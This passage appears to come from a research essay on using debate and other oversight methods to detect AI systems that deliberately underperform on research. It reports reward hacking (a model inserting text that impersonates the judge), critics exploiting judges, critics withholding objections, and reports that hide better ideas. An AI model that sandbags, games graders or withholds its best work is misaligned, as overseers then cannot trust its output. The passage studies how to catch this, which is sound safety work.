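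Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In those cases, debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which is the error that matters most in training because it rewards bad work. The explanation is still tentative because it is based on only five pairs of models.

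In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate did more to keep the grades reliable than to raise accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such text 30% of the way through training, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3% accuracy, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

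Kenton and colleagues also ran the experiment that came closest to testing deliberate underperformance. They instructed the model to give wrong answers, then trained it as usual. It learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction, both with and without a critic. This suggests that imperfect grades can correct a model that gives wrong answers on purpose. But an instruction is easier to override than a learned disposition, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The experiment also did not test a model that gives correct but unambitious answers.

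The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a limit on length, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. They think that training with debate will lead to exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. A 150-word limit might make it hard for a critic to explain what is missing from a research project.

### Critics that hold back

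If developers can't trust a system to do its best research, they may not be able to trust another copy of it to criticise that research. In Redwood Research's notes on exploration hacking, Greenblatt considers critics that almost never point out the most useful flaws. Rewarding the critic for winning the debate discourages this, but only if the critic sometimes raises the good objection. In the calculation above, a critic that withholds half of its successful objections to mediocre reports, while attacking excellent ones as before, lowers u from 0.7 to 0.35. The share of excellent reports after training then falls from 72% to 7%.

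Greenblatt's main answer is to train critics on flaws that people have planted or already know about. Because the flaws are known, a critic that misses them can reliably be given a low grade. For deliberate underperformance, a developer could also take a strong finished project, remove its best experiment, and train the critic to notice what is missing.

Training a critic on planted flaws can't directly teach it to reveal flaws that no person would have found. Greenblatt hopes the critic will sometimes withhold a planted flaw because it wrongly believes nobody else could have found it. Correcting that mistake might start the kind of cascade he describes for exploration hacking, though the evidence for such cascades is weak.

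Using a separate, trusted model as the critic would avoid the problem, but such a model may be too weak. Elasky and colleagues propose a condition that would require the critic to assess the work better than the judge does. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. They concluded that the critic has to keep learning alongside the model it criticises.

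### True reports that leave out the best idea

A debate about whether a report's claims are true would not reveal that its author withheld a much better idea. Buhl and colleagues suggest asking whether a finished paper contains false claims and whether it is informative about the original question, but a mediocre paper can pass both tests.

The same problem arises with the AI adviser in *Unexploitable search*, which never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. One commenter argued that if people can recognise the omission once someone points it out, a critic can lower the adviser's grade by pointing it out. The remaining problem is getting the critic to do so. Another participant gave two exceptions: cases where nobody can find an explanation that people would understand, and cases where each decision looks fine on its own but the decisions together do harm.

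The same commenter also suggested comparing answers side by side, which works only if the judge prefers answers for the right reasons. When Kenton and colleagues had a judge compare two math solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

Pfau and Irving's own proposal is a game between an answering model and a critic model that does not have to explain anything. Before the answering model responds, the critic secretly chooses a test that flags some answers as bad. The answering model wins if the test does not flag its answer. If the test flags it, the critic wins only by producing an answer that scores about as well and passes the test. The answering model can't predict the test, so its best strategy is to vary its answers across everything that scores well. If each bad answer has a good counterpart with a similar grade, at least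 half of the answering model's answers will be good.

This would make it harder for a system to choose mediocre work on purpose, but it would not make excellent work common. There may be many mediocre reports for each excellent one. If 59 out of 60 high-scoring reports are mediocre, a system that picks one at random will still almost always hand in mediocre work.

### Subquestions that still need judgement

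The debate about forgetting ended with a graph that anyone could check, but many research debates would end with a question on which experts disagree. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about whether the next AI agent is scheming. Dividing the overall safety assessment into smaller questions does not remove this one, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment.

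They still think decomposition is useful when the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original. It is an open question whether this is true for the hardest parts of alignment research. Debate adds a difficulty because the debaters influence which question the judge answers. A judge who is right about 95% of subquestions may do much worse if a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards the other 5%. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of question that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

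Several judges may also do better than one. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups of model judges did not improve significantly, even as the groups got larger. When similar models discussed a case, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer. The pattern reversed among more varied models, so using more varied models may help more than adding judges.

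Voting can't correct an error that most of the judges share. Scalable oversight also has to combine the judges' answers into a sound overall conclusion, and according to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods don't do this well when findings are uncertain and correlated.

### Grading by hindsight

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing transfer on research questions that were settled after a model's training cutoff. Developers could also use these questions to grade the model. They can describe an experiment, withhold the published result, ask the model to predict it, and grade the prediction against the actual result. Unpublished studies can also provide results to grade against, as the two NeurIPS submissions did in Kirgis and colleagues' test of research agents.

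Predictions are much easier to grade than research reports. If a model gives a probability q that an experiment will succeed, the developer can deduct (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the best estimate that the model could make is p, its average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p. A model that could say 80% but says 50% gets an average penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.16. With the same significance test that required 1,570 projects of each kind for a small gap between grades, about 56 independent predictions would be enough to reveal the difference.

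However, the answer key covers only experiments that someone has run. If a system withholds a better idea that no researcher has tried, graders have no result to compare it with. A system could also predict results well and still choose poor experiments of its own. Suitable studies are also limited, because each new model has been trained on more of the literature. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training cutoffs, which leave more completed studies to test them on, but the findings may not apply to stronger models.

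They also propose giving an agent a completed project's records up to a certain point, including meeting notes and code, and measuring how well it continues the work compared with the human researchers. This would test decisions as well as predictions. A grader with the full record could notice if the agent repeatedly passed over the direction that later succeeded, although the agent might have made an honest misjudgement.

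The developer could also use completed projects to run the missing test of debate on research. Judges would hear two models argue about what the researchers should try next, and the developer would compare the judges' verdicts with the project's actual results. Projects in which the researchers tried several directions would be the most useful, because the success of one direction does not show that the others would have failed.
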